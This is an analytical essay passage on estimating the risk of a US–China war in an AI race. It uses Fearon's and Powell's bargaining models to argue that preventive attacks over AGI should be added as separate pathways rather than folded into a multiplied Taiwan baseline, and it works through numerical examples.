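Multiplying the baseline is appropriate when AI worsens disputes the baseline already covers, such as the one over Taiwan, but not when the risk is a strike to stop a rival from building AGI. No country has ever fought a war over AGI, so a baseline drawn from past wars excludes this risk, and a forecast based mainly on Taiwan includes little of it. If the possibility of such a strike adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk of war, multiplying the Taiwan risk will give the right total only by chance.

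Bargaining theory explains how a cause can be missing from the record for decades and then start a war.

### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should always be some peaceful division of the disputed territory or influence that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight because each hides its true strength and resolve, so they misjudge each other. Even when both sides know everything, they may fight because neither can rely on the other to keep a deal.

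Preventive war is an example of this second problem. A rising state can promise to stay moderate once it is stronger, but it will then be able to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. According to Fearon, it may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

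According to the general condition in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the two sides' combined gain from keeping the peace.

In a simplified case, two states dispute something worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, whoever won. Each therefore expects 0.4 from fighting, and peace saves them 0.2 in total. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will increase permanently. If it increases by 0.25, the rising state will expect 0.65 from fighting and won't accept less in a peace deal. The declining state can then get at most 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting now.

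| Shift in the chance of winning | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What it expects from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | War |

The rising state could offer everything it has for the first year, but one year counts for little if both sides care about the distant future. (In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction *d* of the stake, and the declining state fights if the shift times 1 − *d* exceeds *d*. With *d* at 0.2, the shift has to exceed 0.25, because the war also destroys a fifth of whatever the extra strength would win.)

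In this example, the chance of preventive war is zero when the shift in power is 0.05 or 0.15, and any multiplier applied to zero still gives zero. So even with a perfect record of how often small shifts led to preventive war, an analyst could not use a multiplier to estimate the chance of preventive war at a shift of 0.25.

Real cases are less clear-cut because outsiders don't know exactly what shift the leaders expect. Suppose an analyst's estimate of the shift has a standard error of 0.05, and war follows if the true figure is above 0.2. The chance of war is 0.1% for an estimated shift of 0.05, 16% for 0.15 and 84% for 0.25. The first increase of 0.10 multiplies the risk by more than 100, and the second by about 5. A constant multiplier for every ten points of power, like the 1.2 used earlier to illustrate the research on expected power shifts, can't reproduce that pattern.

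Jack Levy argues that small shifts in power can also provoke a preventive response, most likely when they cross a threshold of military power. His clearest example is nuclear weapons. AGI might be another such threshold if leaders come to see it as one.

The same theory gives a reason to doubt that the United States or China would deliberately start an all-out war over AGI. If the two sides begin with equal chances, the largest possible shift is 0.5, and in Powell's version even that cannot justify a war that destroys a third or more of the stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than a third. Any attack the theory predicts between these two countries would be a limited one that the attacker expects to contain.

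Whether a limited attack is worthwhile depends on the chance that it escalates. Suppose the attacker would lose 0.05 if the attack stayed contained and its whole stake of 1 in a nuclear war, and the attack would certainly stop the rival's project, preventing a loss of 0.25. The attack would be worthwhile if the chance of escalation was below about 21%. If the attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the limit would fall to about 8%.

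Powell also describes how the expense of deterrence can lead to war, even without a shift in power. A state must spend money every year to keep up with a rival, while winning a war would end that expense. Suppose a state holds half of the stake and spends 0.15 a year on deterring its rival, which leaves it with 0.35. If it expects 0.4 from fighting, war looks better than paying for deterrence indefinitely. Powell thinks President Eisenhower weighed this option in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. An AI race that became more expensive every year could create the same temptation, though the destruction from a nuclear war again makes that temptation weak for the United States and China.

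### How likely an attack over AGI is

The most direct study of this risk is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025) from the research organisation RAND. They work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be "low in absolute terms". They also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

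The second conclusion fits Fearon's model, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. A country that has AGI and expects its rival to catch up is the declining state in that model, because its lead is about to shrink. It would also have proof of what AGI can do, and perhaps better means of attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right and the United States develops AGI first, an American attack on China is more likely than the reverse. Most forecasts about Taiwan assume that China moves first, which also suggests that they cover a different route to war.

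Clark (2025) quotes the revised paper's four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. They are the kind of power shift a country expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first three correspond to quantities in the examples above. The fourth matters because the threat from a stronger rival depends on how likely it is to use its strength. If leaders see a 40% chance that the rival would exploit a shift of 0.25, their expected loss is only 0.1.

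The paper finds the risk highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Clark adds that the danger falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. This follows from Powell's condition because the condition depends on the size of the shift in a single period. In the simplified case, a shift of 0.25 in one year starts a war, but the same shift spread evenly over five years is 0.05 a year, and peace can hold.

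"Low in absolute terms" could mean an annual risk of 0.01% or 0.5%, which comes to about 0.1% or 4% over nine years. Not everyone agrees that the risk is low. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the years before superintelligence and concludes that they contribute to a significant risk of war.

*The Manhattan Trap* makes the strongest case that a race for superintelligence invites attack. It borrows two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, above all if superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent. The United States would avoid a serious risk of war only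 if China didn't realise what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.

An all-out attack on the United States would be as dangerous for China as losing the race. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore suggests that China might try a limited attack, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Since both governments would want to avoid a nuclear war, China might reasonably hope that the Americans would hold back. The paper points out that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because using them would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

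This argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the paper adopts them for the sake of argument and doesn't defend them, so an analyst who wants a probability has to estimate how likely they are. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller gives several reasons to think that the advantage of being first would be smaller, or slower to arrive, than the assumptions require. He expects economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to make wide use of AGI after it appears. China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy them, in which case stealing the research would make more sense than bombing it. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

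Mueller adds that war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. The American AI industry is so spread out that crippling it with bombs or missiles would take a large attack, which the American nuclear arsenal does much to deter. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, makes a similar argument against a proposal that each country deter the other from racing by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to strike.

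Mueller is less reassuring about small attacks. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are cheaper than air strikes and easier to deny, so threats of retaliation deter them less well. A leader who is sure of losing may also take a bad gamble, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Mueller's argument puts AGI no earlier than the 2030s, but that timing now looks less certain. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived.

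The risk of war depends more on what Chinese leaders believe about AI than on who is right about it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American companies probably can't keep their progress secret. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty can make war more or less likely. Leaders who don't know what AGI will do may fear the worst, or they may be unwilling to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

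Mueller's view seems closer to the truth for a large, open attack, and *The Manhattan Trap* is more convincing about a limited one. A rough estimate of the risk from this route comes from multiplying three probabilities: that leaders in either country come to believe AGI would be decisive, that they then attack in a given year, and that the attack grows into a war. If these are 20%, 10% and 10%, the route adds 0.2% a year. A pessimist might say 50%, 20% and 10%, which gives 1%. Both sets of numbers are guesses. The earlier calculation gives some support for the low chance of escalation, since leaders who expected a limited attack to escalate would usually not order it, though they could be wrong.

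### Adding a pathway to the estimate

If AI both strengthens old causes of war and creates new ones, the estimate needs two terms:

total yearly rate = (multiplier × rate from existing pathways) + rate from new pathways

Suppose the risk of war over Taiwan is 1.5% a year, and AI adds a separate 1% risk of war without changing the Taiwan risk. The total is 2.5% a year, or about a 20% chance of war over nine years. Multiplying the Taiwan risk by 1.67 gives the same total. The two methods give different answers only when the Taiwan risk changes, for example if a diplomatic agreement cuts it to 0.5%.

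| Method | Taiwan risk of 1.5% | Taiwan risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.67 | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Add 1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

After the agreement, the chance of war over nine years is about 7% if the analyst multiplies and 13% if the analyst adds. By multiplying, the analyst estimates that the agreement removes 1.67 percentage points of yearly risk, but it removes only 1 point if AI is a separate cause. A government that relied on the multiplied estimate would overestimate the benefit of a settlement over Taiwan and might neglect the remaining risk, most of which comes from AI.

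Other policies affect only the added term. In their revised paper, Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening data centres so that no single attack could stop a project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Such measures make a preventive attack less tempting but do little about a dispute over who governs Taiwan.

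In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength, so sharing AI technology with China could in theory make both countries safer. Mueller lists technology exchange as a way to reassure a rival, but warns that it also makes the rival more capable. Protecting data centres from attack can also conflict with reassuring a rival, because it removes one of the ways the rival could restrain the country that owns them.

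If the routes to war are separate, their yearly rates can be added. Adding their probabilities over a longer period would double-count futures in which both routes lead to war. Two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of leading to war over nine years give a 19% chance of at least one war, not 20%.

### Arguments for keeping a single multiplier

Any total risk can be expressed as a multiple of a baseline above zero, which makes a single multiplier a convenient way to report a result. But the multiplier changes whenever the baseline does. If AI adds 1 percentage point to the annual risk of war, the multiplier is 1.67 for a Taiwan risk of 1.5%, 3 for a risk of 0.5% and 11 for a risk of 0.1%. An analyst who wants to update the multiplier needs to know the added risk, and it is simpler to add that risk directly to the new baseline. Either form works for a single forecast that nobody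 will apply to other conditions.

A better defence is that AI may mostly speed up familiar crises, which would leave little to add. Fearon's later chapter on AGI, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, supports this. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely even if leaders believe that AGI has improved their chances, and sees more danger in an intense crisis or the early days of a war, when each side fears that the other will strike first. Mueller also notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it. Similarly, Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 was a result of its conflict with the United States, not its cause.

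Preventive war isn't new, either. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was only partly right, a baseline drawn from several centuries of great power wars already includes many that began because one side feared the other's growing strength. A strike over AGI would have the same cause, so an analyst who uses such a baseline should add less for it. This doesn't apply to a baseline taken from US–China relations since 1949 or from a Taiwan forecast. It also matters that the wars Taylor described happened before nuclear weapons made fighting so destructive.

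This second defence is probably right about most of AI's effect over the next nine years, so the multiplied term should usually be larger than the added one. But it doesn't justify setting the added term to zero, because omitting a pathway with a small chance of a very large war could still be a serious mistake.

The last defence of the multiplier is that any list of pathways will omit some, and analysts may be tempted to make up a number for each one listed. Omitting a pathway has the same effect on the total as giving it a risk of zero. The panel convened by Hu and colleagues chose eight triggers for an American nuclear deployment, and none concerned AI. A long list can instead overstate the total, because an invented risk of 0.1% a year looks too small to dispute, but ten of them add up to 1%.

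These are good reasons to keep the list short, give a range for each item and check the total against other forecasts. The Metaculus forecast of a 15% chance of war before 2035 implied a yearly rate of about 1.8%. If AI alone contributed 1 percentage point of that, only 0.8 points would be left for Taiwan and everything else, which few of the forecasters would probably accept. The 1% in the example above is likely to be too high, then, unless the forecasters have overlooked this route almost completely. A single multiplier of 1.67 would also be a made-up number, but it would be harder to notice that 40% of the resulting yearly rate depended on it.

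### If the old quarrel vanished

An analyst can decide whether to multiply or add by asking whether the AI risk would disappear if the existing dispute were settled. For example, if Beijing, Taipei and Washington all accepted a settlement of Taiwan's status, any AI risk that disappeared with the dispute would belong in the multiplier, and any that remained would need its own added term.

The settlement has to resolve only the Taiwan dispute, leaving two large powers that still distrust each other. A race for AGI between them would be dangerous by itself. If the settlement ended all hostility between the two countries, almost no AI-related risk of war would remain, because countries rarely fear a friend's strength; the United States, for example, has not considered bombing British nuclear facilities.

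**Faster escalation.** AI that shortens decision times can only speed up a crisis that something else has started. Without a dispute over Taiwan, there would be fewer crises to speed up and most of this risk would disappear, so the analyst should multiply. Fearon's 1995 paper treats the advantage of striking first in much the same way. In theory, a large enough advantage could cause a war between states with no other dispute, but Fearon doubts that this happens. European leaders didn't reason that way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. Fearon finds it more plausible that such an advantage makes other disputes harder to settle.

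The multiplier for faster escalation applies to every dispute that could produce a crisis, including those in the South China Sea and Korea. A Taiwan settlement would not resolve those disputes, so the analyst should still apply the multiplier to the baseline risk that remains.

**Automated command.** An automated system could launch nuclear weapons after a false alarm even if the two countries had no dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. They also warn that an adversary could manipulate AI systems and that officials might rely on them too much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic about the near term.

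Officials might believe a warning of a surprise attack during a blockade, but in a calm year they have good reason to doubt it and time to check. So as long as people can still stop a launch, most of the danger from automation depends on a crisis and belongs in the multiplier. The analyst should add only a small amount for a failure in peacetime, and more if either country removes people from the decision to launch.

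**A blockade over chips.** China could blockade Taiwan to deny the United States the advanced chips made there, or to force an end to the restrictions on selling such chips to China. Settling Taiwan's status would leave some of this risk in place, and the effect would depend on the terms. If Taiwan stayed separate and China accepted this, China would still lack the chips, but it would have given up the claim that makes a blockade seem legitimate to its own public. If Taiwan joined China peacefully, Beijing would control the factories, which would give the United States a new reason to worry. The analyst should count a blockade mainly about sovereignty as part of the Taiwan risk, to which the multiplier applies, and add a small separate risk for a blockade that would happen only because of chips.

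Sabotaging a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI would make sense to leaders who feared its future power, whatever happened to Taiwan. The risk of war from such an attack should be added to the multiplied baseline. But the same attack during a war over Taiwan isn't a separate route to war, because the war has already started.

An attack on a data centre is also not by itself a war under the usual definition, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. A cyberattack that destroyed a training run might kill nobody. The added term should cover only attacks that lead to that many deaths, which is why the estimate above includes a chance of escalation. Past attacks on nuclear programmes are a poor guide to that chance, since none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

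### A US–China estimate both ways

A reasonable baseline without AI is a 10% chance of war over nine years, or about 1.2% a year. The 10% figure is near the top of the range that the historical record supports and at the bottom of the AI-free range implied by the main Metaculus forecast. The simplest estimate multiplies the whole rate by 1.5, which gives 1.8% a year and a 15% chance of war over the nine years.

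To treat the pathways separately, the analyst first has to divide the baseline risk among the existing ones. The table uses an assumed Taiwan share of three-quarters. The analyst then multiplies the risk from each existing pathway by 1.2 or 1.3 to account for AI, and adds the risk from the new ones. All of these inputs are judgements, chosen to give the same total as the simple method so that the two are easy to compare.

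| Pathway | Yearly rate without AI | Effect of AI | Yearly rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | 0.90% | × 1.3 | 1.17% |
| Other existing disputes | 0.30% | × 1.2 | 0.36% |
| Attack on an AI project that grows into war | 0 | + 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Blockade only over chips | 0 | + 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Failure of automated command in peacetime | 0 | + 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Total | 1.20% | | 1.80% |

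AI adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimated risk of a US–China war. A little over half of that comes from existing disputes and the rest from new routes to war. The multiplier is higher for Taiwan than for the other disputes because Taiwan makes the chips both countries want and a war there would probably involve both sides' most advanced weapons.

Suppose a settlement cuts the Taiwan rate without AI from 0.9% to 0.1% a year. The remaining baseline is 0.4% a year, which the simple method multiplies by 1.5 to get 0.6%. Treating the pathways separately gives 0.76%. The next table shows both results over nine years. It also includes a version in which the risk from attacks on AI projects is 1% a year, as the pessimist's guesses implied. In that version, the simple method needs a multiplier of about 2.2 to match the total before the settlement.

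| Yearly risk from attacks on AI projects | War within nine years, no settlement | After a settlement, single multiplier | After a settlement, separate pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 21% | 8% | 13% |

With the lower risk, the choice of method hardly matters, because a settlement would be very valuable in either case and a difference of one or two percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline. With the higher risk, a single multiplier would make the settlement look much more effective than it is. An analyst who thinks attacks on AI projects are unlikely can therefore keep the single multiplier, but someone persuaded by *The Manhattan Trap* shouldn't use it to compare policies.

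The estimate with separate pathways can also show how much protecting data centres would reduce the risk of war. If dispersing the centres halved the risk of an attack that grows into war, the chance of war over nine years would fall from 21% to 17% in the pessimistic version, but only from 15% to 14% in the other version.
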